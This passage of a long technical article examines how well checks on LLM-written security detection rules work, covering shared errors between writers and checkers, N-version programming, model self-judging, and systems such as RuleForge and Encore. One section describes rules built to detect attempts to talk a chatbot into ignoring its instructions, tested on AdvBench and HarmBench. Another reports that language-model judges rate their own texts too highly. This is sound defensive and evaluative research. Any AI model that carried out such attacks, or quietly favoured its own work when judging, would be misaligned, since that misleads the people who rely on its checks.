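The numbers in the table are illustrative, based on the assumptions that 400 of 1,000 drafts are faulty (f = 0.4) and that the checker passes 95% of good rules (g = 0.95).

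| Chance of missing a fault (m) | Faulty rules accepted | Good rules accepted | Faulty share of accepted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | 570 | 12% |
| 0.4 | 160 | 570 | 22% |
| 0.7 | 280 | 570 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 380 | 570 | 40% |

In the last row, the checker passes good and faulty rules equally often, so the accepted rules are no better than the drafts. A weak checker can also look more accurate than it is. At m = 0.7, it rejects 150 rules, of which 120 are faulty. A team that reviewed only the rejections would find the checker right 80% of the time, even though a third of the rules the checker accepted are faulty.

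Mistaken beliefs shared by the writer and the checker raise m, the share of faults the checker misses. Suppose the checker misses every fault caused by such beliefs and 20% of the rest. If shared beliefs cause a quarter of the faults, m rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If they cause five eighths, it rises to 0.7.

Adding more checkers doesn't help if they all miss the same faults. Two independent checkers that each miss 20% of faults (m = 0.2) would together miss only 4%, and the faulty share of accepted rules would fall from 12% to about 3%. If the second checker accepted and rejected exactly the same rules as the first, the share would stay at 12%.

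### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. The method works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

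Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, and then ran on a million more. Twenty-three of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases.

If the 27 versions fail independently with probabilities p₁ to p₂₇, the chance that none fails on a given case, P₀, is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ). If P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails, the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) gives 127 as the expected number of cases with two or more failures under independence. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, including two in which eight versions failed.

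About half of the faults involved two or more versions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the comparison had limited precision. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer handled only one of the two angles that can occur. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another fail 37 times, and the first version also failed on every input where the second did.

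Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people get them wrong in the same way. They also suggested that compilers and tests more easily catch the mistakes that only one person makes. If so, the faults that survive a first round of checking are more likely to be shared.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and three former students objected that the experiment was a small class project with casual development and too little testing, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied around 1990, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that their versions failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. They found no evidence that the critics had ever tested independence. A NASA-led team that included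 one of the critics tested independence on 20 other programs and also rejected it.

Only a narrow finding survived this dispute. Failures in these programs were not independent, so calculations that assume independence can overstate reliability. Knight and Leveson didn't claim that N-version programming was useless, and they accepted that professional programmers might produce different results. In 2005, Lyu, who had been one of the critics, and his coauthors Cai and Vouk still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

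According to the reply, if programmers are likely to make a certain mistake, the people who construct the test data are likely to make it too.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents that write and run code. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which the specification called for and which can be different.

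Majority voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it the average would have been about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that program. Voting helped much less against the shared mistake. Only 68% of groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs, and the groups that did fail did so on more than 400 inputs on average.

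### Models as judges of their own work

In these experiments, each program was written without sight of the others. A checker usually sees the work it judges, which creates another problem if it favours work like its own. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that language models tended to score their own texts above others that people considered equally good. A year earlier, Huang and colleagues found that models asked to reconsider their reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve their answers and sometimes made them worse. Both studies tested models that are now old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

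A judge can also overrate a related model without favouring it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used leading models as judges, treating each one's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The overrating was especially strong for some models from the judge's own company.

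Each judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked down right answers that differed from its own wrong ones. If judges of detection rules behave similarly, a weak judge will pass faulty rules, which raises m in the formula, and reject good rules from a better writer, which lowers g.

### Tests that repeat the fault

When a model writes tests, it decides what result each one should expect, so the tests still depend on its judgment, even though they seem more objective than its opinion because a computer runs them. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how well such tests catch a model's own mistakes.

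In one experiment, five models wrote ten solutions to each of a large set of Python problems. For each problem, the faulty solution that failed the fewest existing tests was kept. The model that had written it then wrote new tests, either in a conversation that contained the faulty code or in a new one that contained only the task description. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when the conversation contained the faulty code and 25% when it contained only the task description.

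Starting a new conversation didn't help if it included the code. When the researchers supplied both the task description and the faulty code, the tests caught 9 to 18 percentage points fewer faults than with the description alone, depending on the model. Adding the description to the code made little difference, so the models seemed to rely on the code once they could see it.

Asking Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to question and correct its tests didn't close the gap either. It wrote 78% more tests than it did from the description alone, but caught fewer faults. In many cases, tests written from the description triggered the faulty behaviour less often than the others. They still caught more faults, so they must have stated the correct result more often.

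The same thing could easily happen with a detection rule. Di Filippo and colleagues give an example of a rule that watched port 22 instead of 2222. A model that wrote a test from that rule would probably send the simulated attack to port 22 too. The rule would fire, and the test would pass even though the port was wrong.

These experiments used code that the model had written itself. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) show in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* that a similar problem arises with mistakes the model didn't make. They tested 11 models on real bugs from open-source Java projects. When the models saw the faulty code, 2.98% of their tests exposed the bug, compared with 8.51% when they saw the corrected code. Both figures are low partly because much of the faulty code behaves correctly on most inputs.

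Corrected code isn't available in practice, so Zhao and colleagues also tried having a model read the faulty code, describe what it was supposed to do, and then write tests from the description alone. The table shows the average number of program functions, out of 318, in which the tests exposed a bug.

| What the model saw when writing tests | Functions with an exposed bug |
|---|---|
| Faulty code | 45 |
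| Faulty code and the description | 52 |
| The description only | 73 |

So reading the faulty code was harmful even when the model hadn't written it. A checker from another company may be misled in the same way if it reads the rule first. Checkers may do better if they start from the vulnerability description or the traffic and read the rule only afterwards.

The results roughly indicate how large m can be. The tests in the Python experiment missed about 75% of the faults when the model saw only the description and 86% when it had written the code in the same conversation. The researchers had chosen faults that were hard to find, so these rates are too high for an ordinary mix of faults. But *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that model-written tests caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even when the models received inputs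 that triggered the faults and a specification of the correct behaviour. An m of 0.7 is therefore plausible for checks of this kind, though none of these studies tested detection rules.

### Whether a different company's model solves the problem

Using a model from another company reduces the overlap in mistakes but doesn't remove it. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and combined the solutions by majority vote. They compared the improvement from voting with the improvement expected if the solutions failed independently.

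| How the three solutions differed | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|
| All from the same model | 27% |
| From at least two models | 44% |
| All from the same type of prompt | 41% |
| From at least two types of prompt | 44% |

Changing the model mattered much more than changing the prompt. The best pairing, OpenAI's GPT-OSS with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59%, while some pairs of weaker models gained very little. Even the most reliable pairing did slightly worse than GPT-OSS alone, so adding a weaker second model isn't always worthwhile.

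Solutions failed together more often on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Some failures that looked different had the same cause. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most resulted from the same error in reasoning. Similarly, two checkers could give different reasons for accepting a faulty rule while both repeating the mistake that made it wrong.

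Ron and colleagues found even less benefit from switching agents. Among pairs in which both programs had faults, 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%).

Kim and colleagues studied a much larger group of models. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. After allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. So most of the overlap must have other causes, such as similar training data or wrong answers that look tempting to any reader.

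More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this, because where the key is wrong, two models that both gave the true answer would be counted as making the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse for code, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. It isn't clear which pattern would hold for detection rules.

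Models' errors also overlap outside code and multiple-choice questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures also come from other research, but the gap is still large.

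### When a second look helps

Checking can be easier than writing. To write a rule from a traffic capture, a model has to find the malicious connections, decide which features matter and express them in the rule language. A checker can look up the answers to narrower questions, such as which port the software uses. This way, a model may well catch a mistake that it would have made as the writer.

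Model-written tests can also do well when the model is told what to look for. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that they caught 69% of 29 real bugs in Python programs, while existing human-written tests caught 17.2%. The comparison favours the model, which received relevant context and wrote tests for bugs at the time of their repair, while the human tests were general-purpose. But a team that has just learned that a rule missed an attack is in a similar position, and a model could be useful for writing a test that prevents the same miss from happening again.

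Prompts that ask for criticism have mixed results. Konstantinou and colleagues found that self-verification didn't make up for seeing the faulty code. Zhao and colleagues got better tests when they asked the model to look for logical mistakes and missing cases before describing the intended behaviour, but they then removed the code. Critical prompts may therefore work best when they produce a separate account of what the rule should do, which the checker can use instead of the draft.

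Newer models may be better checkers than these results suggest, since Konstantinou and colleagues mostly tested small, cheap models, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest ones. Still, when Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. A more capable model isn't necessarily a more independent checker either. In the Java experiment, the models that wrote the most bug-exposing tests when given correct code also wrote the most tests that treated the buggy behavior as correct when given faulty code.

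A better model also writes fewer faulty rules. If f fell from 40% to 10% in the earlier example, even a checker with m = 0.7 would leave about 8% of the accepted rules faulty, compared with the 12% that the much better checker left with the original drafts. But the remaining faults would probably be the hardest for the model to recognise, so m could rise as f falls.

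## When the model writes the tests and judges the rule

Most of the evidence on shared mistakes comes from ordinary programs and exam questions, but *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) deals with detection rules. It describes an internal Amazon Web Services system of the same name, in which a language model writes a rule for attacks on web software, invents the requests that test it, and estimates how likely the rule is to fail. Recorded traffic and security engineers then provide checks from outside the model.

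Amazon built RuleForge because new vulnerabilities appear faster than people can write rules for them. In 2025 the US National Vulnerability Database published more than 48,000, and there were over 15 times as many high-severity ones as one internal team could cover by hand. RuleForge works from templates written for Nuclei, an open-source vulnerability scanner. A template describes a vulnerability and gives examples of malicious requests. It doesn't include the similar-looking harmless requests that are most likely to trigger a rule by mistake, so the model has to make those up.

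For each vulnerability, the model drafts five rules in parallel and can revise each one up to five times. A rule has to get through five stages:

1. The model writes seven malicious and three benign web requests, and the rule must classify at least eight of the ten correctly.
2. A model judge estimates how likely the rule is to miss attacks and to match the wrong thing.
3. RuleForge runs the rule on a random sample of Amazon's real web traffic, up to five billion records a month. The matching requests must come from between 10 and 500 internet addresses.
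4. RuleForge looks up those addresses in Amazon's threat intelligence, which must list more than 70% of them as malicious.
5. A security engineer reviews the rule.

The traffic and reputation checks apply only to rules that don't inspect the body of a request, the part that carries submitted data such as a completed form. If a rule does inspect the body, only the model-written tests and the model judge check it before it reaches the engineer.

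### Ten invented requests

A pass mark of eight out of ten allows some poor rules through.

| Behaviour of the rule | Malicious requests caught | Benign requests ignored | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on everything | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 7 | Fail |
| Flags two benign requests | 7 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 8 | Pass |
| Makes one error of each kind | 6 of 7 | 2 of 3 | 8 | Pass |
| Misses two attacks | 5 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 8 | Pass |
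| Never fires | 0 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 3 | Fail |

A rule that fires on every request scores seven out of ten, one point short of passing, and would pass if it ignored just one of the three harmless requests. Garg and colleagues allow two errors because the model sometimes mislabels its own test requests, and a good rule shouldn't fail because of a bad test. The passing rules they give as examples make only one error each, but the stated threshold is eight.

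Suppose a rule catches every attack but also flags 80% of the harmless requests that resemble attacks. It fails only if it flags all three harmless test requests, so its chance of passing is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If the model drafted five such rules and each had its own independent tests, the chance that at least one would pass would be 96%.

Removing the allowance would be of limited help, because three harmless requests are too few to show that a rule's false positive rate is low. By the bound given earlier, a rule that flags none of the three could still have a false positive rate as high as about 63%. For a rule that flags two of them and still passes, the limit is about 98%. Both limits are far above the rate a usable rule needs. They also assume the requests are a random sample of harmless traffic, which three requests invented by one model are not.

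The seven malicious requests are a more serious test of recall, but the model bases them on the same template examples as the rule. One of the published rules covers a flaw in an add-on for Jira, a project-tracking program, that lets an attacker read files on the server. The rule requires the exact address of the vulnerable page and a particular sequence of characters that moves up through the server's folders. Test requests modelled on the template's example would probably contain both, so the rule would catch them. A request that achieved the same result in another form would be a harder test, but the model would have to generate it, and if it had done so earlier, it could have written the rule to cover that form.

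The invented requests are still useful for catching obvious faults. A rule that checks the wrong part of the request will usually fail the test, which takes almost no effort to run. The test works best as a quick filter before a stronger check.

### Asking a model what is wrong with the rule

RuleForge's developers first asked the model to state its confidence as it wrote each rule. The answers always fell between 0.7 and 0.9 and didn't help separate good rules from bad ones.

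They then ask a separate judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two questions based on what human reviewers look for. The first is the probability that the rule misses some of the malicious requests described, and the second is the probability that it targets a feature that merely accompanies the vulnerability. Subtracting each answer from 1 gives a sensitivity score, which must reach 0.5, and a specificity score, which must reach 0.7. If either is too low, the writer receives the judge's reasons and tries again.

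The specificity question is an imperfect substitute for asking about false alarms, because the judge is given the rule and the description of the vulnerability but not the traffic. A rule that targets an incidental feature causes no false alarms if harmless visitors never send that feature, while a rule that targets the right feature causes many at a site where ordinary software sends it all day.

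To evaluate the judge, Garg and colleagues multiplied the two scores and calculated the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) on 100 generated rules. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good rule scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The judge reached 0.75. With 100 rules, the margin of error is roughly 0.1 either way, assuming about half of them were good. The scores were less reliable as probabilities, differing on average by 17 percentage points from the share of similarly scored rules that turned out to be good.

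We can't work out how many faulty rules get through from an AUROC alone, because that also depends on the cut-off. We can make a rough estimate if the scores of good and faulty rules follow bell curves of equal width. In the earlier example, 40% of drafts were faulty. A judge with an AUROC of 0.75 that passed 95% of the good rules would also pass about 76% of the faulty ones, and 35% of the accepted rules would be faulty. A stricter judge with the same AUROC that passed only 70% of the good rules would pass about 33% of the faulty ones, and the faulty share would fall to 24%. RuleForge can use a strict judge because the model can write another draft whenever the judge rejects a good one.

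The reputation of the matched addresses determined which of the 100 rules counted as good. This outside check makes the result much more informative than agreement between two models would be. But it covers only matched requests, so it can reveal little about the attacks that a rule misses. The 0.75 therefore mostly measures how well the judge spots rules that match the wrong things. The reputation check also excludes rules that inspect request bodies. The judge matters most for those rules, and its accuracy on them is unknown.

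The wording of the questions made a clear difference. The judge did better when asked how likely a rule was to have problems than when asked how likely it was to have none. It did worse with general questions about false positives and false negatives than with questions drawn from experts. The paper doesn't mention testing the wordings on a separate set of detection rules, so some of the best version's advantage may be luck.

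The researchers also compared the judge's written reasons with those of human experts for nine rules. In one case, both noticed that a pattern for database attacks was too loose, and the judge explained that it would match any parameter containing a single quotation mark. The reasons agreed for six rules. Garg and colleagues note that six of nine isn't distinguishable from chance if the chance of agreement is 50%, although two written critiques would rarely agree that often by accident. In the other three cases, the judge was overconfident and missed limitations that the humans had found, which is the kind of mistake that lets faulty rules through.

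In RuleForge, Claude models both wrote and judged the rules, and the researchers warn that the judge may favor work from its own model family. It may also share the writer's mistaken beliefs. The researchers leave testing a judge from a different family to future work, so the size of either effect is unknown.

### What the judge added to the invented tests

Garg and colleagues ran RuleForge twice on the same 50 vulnerabilities to test whether the judge improved the rules. In the baseline run, RuleForge used only the invented requests to decide whether to accept a rule, and it told the writer only how many of them the rule had classified correctly. In the other run, the judge also scored each rule, and the writer received its criticism when a score was too low.

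Both runs produced the same number of true positive rules. The run with the judge had 67% fewer false positives and 71% fewer rules that matched no addresses. "False positives" here seems to mean bad rules that the system accepted, not false alarms on individual requests. The result suggests that the invented requests were a weak test, because all of the bad rules in the baseline run had passed it.

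The size of the improvement is uncertain. The paper gives percentages without counts, and a fall from three bad rules to one would also be 67%. The abstract describes the reduction as a production result, but the only comparison in the paper is this experiment. The judge also both rejected rules and advised the writer. A run that used the judge's scores to reject rules but withheld its criticism from the writer would have shown which role mattered more. In the Yamamoto and Katsurai experiments described earlier, diagnosing each failure improved the results considerably, so the advice may account for much of the gain here too.

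### Evidence from outside the model

The traffic check tests a rule against far more than three harmless requests. A rule that matched even a tiny fraction of ordinary visitors would exceed the limit of 500 addresses. Real traffic also includes behaviour that the model wouldn't have generated.

A correct rule for a flaw that nobody has yet attacked may match fewer than ten addresses, too few for this check to give a verdict. A rule that matches 500 addresses can pass with almost 150 that threat intelligence doesn't list as malicious. Some of those may be unreported attackers, but others may be ordinary customers. Garg and colleagues prioritize precision because a false positive would mark an ordinary user as a bad actor.

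A bad reputation applies to an address rather than to each request it sends. Machines that scan the internet for weaknesses try many attacks and also send harmless requests. A rule could therefore pass the reputation check by matching a scanner's other requests, without detecting the vulnerability in the rule's title. Passing the check is good evidence that a rule mostly matches attackers, but somebody still has to confirm that it matches the right attack.

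That is partly the job of the security engineers, who review every rule that passes the automatic stages. Amazon limits how many vulnerabilities RuleForge processes to avoid overwhelming them. In the last four months of 2025, RuleForge's output was 336% higher than that of human rule writers. The paper doesn't give the share of submitted rules that the engineers rejected, which would be the best measure of how many bad rules the model-based checks let through.

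In a small experiment, the researchers adapted RuleForge to work from ordinary text, such as blog posts and database entries, without example requests. Given ten vulnerabilities, the model wrote rules for eight and declined the other two. Human evaluators found four of the eight suitable, some only after minor changes. They most often rejected a rule because no rule for web requests could have dealt with the vulnerability. Invented tests can easily miss this kind of error, which the evaluators caught, because a model that wrongly treats a flaw as visible in web requests will write tests based on the same mistake.

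### Tests built from the rule itself

In RuleForge, the tests and the rule come from the same examples. A test built directly from the rule is even weaker, and *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) measures how misleading the results of such a test can be. The paper's system doesn't use a language model to write rules. When a simulated attack on a company's own software gets through, a program looks up the attack's category in a library of 23 templates and fills in the matching Sigma rule. Some of the attacks target ordinary websites, and others try to talk a chatbot into ignoring its instructions.

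As a basic check, the program took the first keyword in each rule, put it into an artificial log line, and ran the rule on that line. All 15 rules tested this way fired, because a rule that searches for a word will always fire on a line that contains it. Maiorano calls this true positive rate self-referential and uses it only to confirm that the testing software works.

The rules for chatbot attacks then faced AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests that had played no part in writing the templates.

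| Test material | Version of the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Log lines made from each rule's first keyword | First | 15 of 15 rules fired |
| AdvBench, simulated matching | First | 0 of 50 requests caught |
| AdvBench, simulated matching | Revised | 30 of 50 caught |
| AdvBench, real log system | Revised | 15 of 50 caught |
| HarmBench, real log system | Revised | 7 of 50 caught |
| Harmless chatbot prompts, real log system | Revised | 2 of 26 flagged |

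The first version caught nothing because its keywords came from well-known tricks for getting around a chatbot's restrictions, while the AdvBench requests ask for something harmful in plain language. Maiorano then added words and patterns that suggest harmful intent. Because the AdvBench failure prompted this revision, AdvBench no longer fully counts as held-out data. HarmBench, another public collection, is the cleaner test, and the revised rules caught 14% of its requests. They also flagged 7.7% of the harmless prompts, so a harmful request was less than twice as likely as a harmless one to cause an alert.

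The same kind of rule scored 100% on a test made from its own text and 0% on requests from elsewhere. HarmBench does cover some subjects for which nobody had written a template, and Maiorano presents the rules only as starting points for an analyst.

Testing in the real log system exposed another problem. The changes needed to run the website-attack rules there had left them unable to match the field they searched, so they raised no alerts on 50 harmless web records. Although zero false alerts looks like a perfect result, Maiorano reports it as a fault in the rules.

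A language model that reads its own rule before writing a test, as in the earlier example of the wrong port, does something similar. The test's dependence on the rule is harder to see, though, because the model may surround the keyword with realistic details.

### What "validated" means in other systems

Papers on other systems that write rules with language models also describe the rules as valid, validated or verified. These words can mean that a rule's syntax is correct, that it agrees with a threat report or an expert's rule, or that it detects an attack.

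*From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSigma, which turns threat reports into Sigma rules. It divides the reported attack into steps, finds existing rules that resemble each step, and has a model adapt them. A judge then checks whether the new rule would detect the step, has sensible logic and is formatted correctly. The same model can write and judge the rule. Writing and judging repeat until the judge gives the rule at least 8 out of 10, or until five rounds have passed.

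The paper defines a valid rule as one that compiles and detects at least one relevant malicious event. However, its validity figures are based on whether a standard tool can convert a rule into a query for a log system, and the evaluation does not describe running the rules on logs. The results are averages over five reports on APT41, a hacking group.

| Model | Valid rules without the judge | Valid rules with the judge |
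|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.4% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.4% | 100% |
| Lily, a small model trained for security work | 49.8% | 76.2% |

The judge clearly helped with these errors, but the conversion tool already finds them, and a program could return the tool's error messages to the writer without a judge, as other systems do. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues didn't compare the judge with that simpler loop or measure how well the judge finds faults that the tool can't, such as a condition that is too broad.

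Several of AutoSigma's other measures compare the rules with the report. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the system's rules contained 95.6% of the indicators in the report, such as malicious addresses. GPT-4o, prompted without the rest of the system, included 17.6%. A system can score higher on this measure by copying details from the report, even though the researchers point out that such indicators don't stay useful for long.

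Agreement with expert rules is a better measure. On 20 blog posts about attacks on cloud services, AutoSigma fully covered 83% of the experts' rules, while an earlier system covered 74%. AutoSigma also wrote an average of 12 rules per post that had no expert counterpart. The researchers count these as newly discovered detections, but without running them on logs, nobody can tell how many would detect an attack and how many would only add false alarms.

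Besides the load check and benign replay mentioned earlier, the chain of verification in *GenTI* compares the rule's logic with the attack's entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This comparison isn't fully independent of the rule, because the system searches for the entry partly with indicators taken from the draft rule. If the model misunderstood the attack, the search could return an entry that fits the misunderstanding, and the rule would then agree with it.

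GenTI's headline quality score of 89.4% combines four measures. Syntax, similarity to an expert's rule and agreement on the catalogue entry make up 70% of it. The remaining 30% is security effectiveness, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless items that raise no alert. A set of rules that never fired would get 50% on that measure.

The paper also reports detection rates on recorded traffic, which are more useful, but the figures are inconsistent. The rate for unseen attacks is 87.4% in one passage and 88.4% in another, and the rate for known attacks is 98.2% or 94.2%. Combined with the reported false positive rate of 2.3%, any of these would give an effectiveness score above 92%, yet the results table gives 85.9%. The measures may come from different data. The paper also doesn't specify what the 2.3% is a percentage of. If it is connections, a network with a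 million harmless connections a day would get 23,000 false alarms a day.

Published descriptions of FALCON, which writes Snort and YARA rules from threat reports, are vaguer. Ur Rehman and colleagues say it has explicit validation, and Garg and colleagues say it has multi-phase validation and 95% accuracy. Neither group specifies whether the 95% refers to rules that load, match a report or detect an attack.

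*From Texts to Rules* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIGMERGE, a system that extracts commands from threat reports, writes a structured description of each attack, and then produces a Sigma rule. Its self-validation step corrects the description, not the rule. For example, it looks up whether a numbered software weakness exists and has the right name. This uses outside information, so the step doesn't rely only on the model's own judgment, but a correct description can still lead to a bad rule. In a test of the system's components, adding the step raised the score for similarity to expert rules only from 40.5 to 41.3 out of 100. Other improvements brought the full system to 74.7.

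Cai and colleagues then tested the rules by recreating attacks from ten threat reports on virtual machines and sending the logs to a monitoring system. All ten rules had valid syntax, but only eight detected the attack. In one failure, the researchers couldn't reproduce the attack's command. In the other, the command ran, but the rule's conditions were too strict to match the attack the model had based it on.

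The researchers also tested the rules on 200 variants of the malicious commands and 600 harmless commands that resembled them. The rules missed 24 of the variants (12.0%) and flagged 43 of the harmless commands (7.17%). The false alarm rate would probably be much lower for everyday activity, because the researchers chose harmless commands that looked suspicious. The miss rate is based on only ten attacks. If each attack had 20 variants, a single rule that missed every variant of its attack could account for 20 of the 24 misses.

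The expert rules for the same attacks determined which commands counted as harmless. If a generated rule caught a malicious command that the expert rule had missed, it would therefore have been counted as a false positive. The maintainers of the official Sigma collection accepted four of the project's rules, which is some evidence that its rules can add to what experts have written.

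## How rules do on attacks and traffic they were not written from

A detection rule has to handle attacks that other people launch, on networks its writer has never seen. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) tests rules from two recent language models under these conditions, using logs of attacks on 45 known vulnerabilities, mostly in web applications. Every logged attack used different exploit code from the code the rule writers saw. The security company Splunk had recorded the attacks on 33 of the vulnerabilities for a public collection, and the researchers recorded the other 12.

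Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each received a public exploit for every vulnerability, a description of the target's logs, the rule format and one worked example. The researchers compared them with Encore, a program of their own that contains no language model. Encore works in three steps:

1. It reads the exploit's code without running it and works out the values, such as web addresses and commands, that the exploit would send.
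2. It looks up the effects of each function in a table that took the researchers about nine working days to build, and keeps only the actions that would appear in the target's logs.
3. It turns these actions into rules. A request rule matches requests to the vulnerable part of the application, a payload rule also looks for distinctive text from the exploit, and a host rule looks for what the exploit does on the server, such as writing a file.

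| | Encore | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities whose attack the rules detected, of 45 | 43 | 32 | 31 |
| Detected through the exploit's own text or its effects on the server | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Pairs in which the rules for one vulnerability fired on the logs of another, of 1,964 | 5 | 37 | 31 |
| Harmless requests flagged by payload and host rules, of 2,486 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

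The models' rules missed roughly three attacks in ten. They also fired on the wrong attack six or seven times as often as Encore's rules, mostly because some of them matched requests to any page instead of only the vulnerable one.

All the legitimate requests that the models' payload rules flagged went to GeoServer, a program for publishing maps. Each model's rules flagged 12 of the 51 legitimate requests to GeoServer. The paper doesn't specify whether the two models' rules flagged the same 12. If they did, having either model check the other's rules might not have prevented these false alarms.

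The models wrote their rules once, with no tools and no chance to load, run or review them, so their results show only how the rules perform without self-validation. Replaying the source sample improved recall considerably in RuleAutoPilot, so these models would probably have detected more attacks if they could have tried their rules in an engine. But a rule that accepts any page would still have passed a replay of the attack.

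The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers designed the rule format and the matching program along with Encore, and the models saw only one example of the format. But the researchers fixed Encore's settings before choosing the vulnerabilities. All 45 became public between 2019 and 2025, so the models had probably read about many of them in training.

Encore's 43 detections are also less useful than they seem, because 31 of them relied only on request rules, which flag ordinary visitors too. In a simulation of normal use, request rules flagged 6,219 of 23,512 harmless requests (26%), so Shoaib and colleagues recommend them for investigations, not for alerts. The last row of the table leaves out request rules for all three writers. The paper doesn't report how many harmless requests the models' request rules flagged.

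Still, the models were not clearly better than a fairly mechanical method. A simpler version of Encore, which used an off-the-shelf code analyser to collect text from the exploits, detected 34 of the attacks and fired on 14 wrong pairs.

### Rules that pass their own tests and fire on the wrong attack

Splunk's human experts have written rules for 30 of the vulnerabilities in the company's log collection. Splunk tests each rule on a recording of the attack it should detect, and all 30 pass. Encore's rules, written without access to those recordings, detected 28 of the 30 attacks.

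The order reversed when Shoaib and colleagues ran each rule on the recordings of the other attacks. Splunk's rules fired on 20 of the 854 pairs of rule and recording, and Encore's fired on two. One Splunk rule, for the file-sharing product Citrix ShareFile, caused 120 of the 166 mistaken alerts.

Splunk's tests couldn't have revealed this, because they run each rule only on the attack it targets. Replaying harmless data might not have revealed it either, because Splunk's rules for these vulnerabilities raised no alerts on three public collections of such data, which included 50,000 web requests and more than 108,000 events from individual computers.

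When a rule fires on an attack other than the one it was written for, the alert is still better than none, because an attack is under way. But it directs the analyst to a flaw in a product the attacker may not have touched. It also suggests that the rule matches something more general than the vulnerability in its title, so harmless software might trigger it too.

The models' first drafts compare better with the experts' rules on this measure. Splunk's rules fired on 2.3% of their wrong pairs, Claude's on 1.9% and GPT-6 Astra's on 1.6%. The models' rules were tested on a larger set of pairs, but Encore's rate was almost the same on both sets (0.23% and 0.25%), so the two sets were probably about equally hard. The experts' rules were clearly better at detecting the intended attacks, which is the only thing Splunk's tests check.

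Encore was also put through a harder test for false alarms, which was not run on the models' rules. For six vulnerabilities, the researchers replayed the exploit with an ordinary user's value in place of the malicious one. The payload rules fired on all six exploits and on none of the harmless copies, while the request rules fired on both. A harmless copy is much harder to tell from an attack than a random page visit is, so a few copies can expose faults that thousands of ordinary requests would miss.

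### An agent's email rules and the human rules they replaced

The models in Encore's comparison had no tools, but *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that had many. The agent, ADÉ, is a product of Sublime Security, an email security company that employs all the paper's authors. ADÉ analyses one malicious email and writes a rule to detect others like it. It then checks the rule's syntax, runs it on the original email and searches past email for further matches. Other agents review the matches and criticise the rule, and ADÉ revises it.

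The researchers removed rules written by Sublime's human engineers from ADÉ's reference material, one at a time. Each time, they gave ADÉ an email that the removed rule would have caught and asked it to write a replacement. They then ran the original rule and the replacement on about 45,000 emails that Sublime had received for analysis over 14 days, and labelled the relevant ones by hand.

They used three measures. The first is an accuracy score that averages a rule's precision with the share of its hits that are both malicious and missed by every other rule in the company's collection:

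score = ½ × (malicious hits / all hits + unique malicious hits / all hits)
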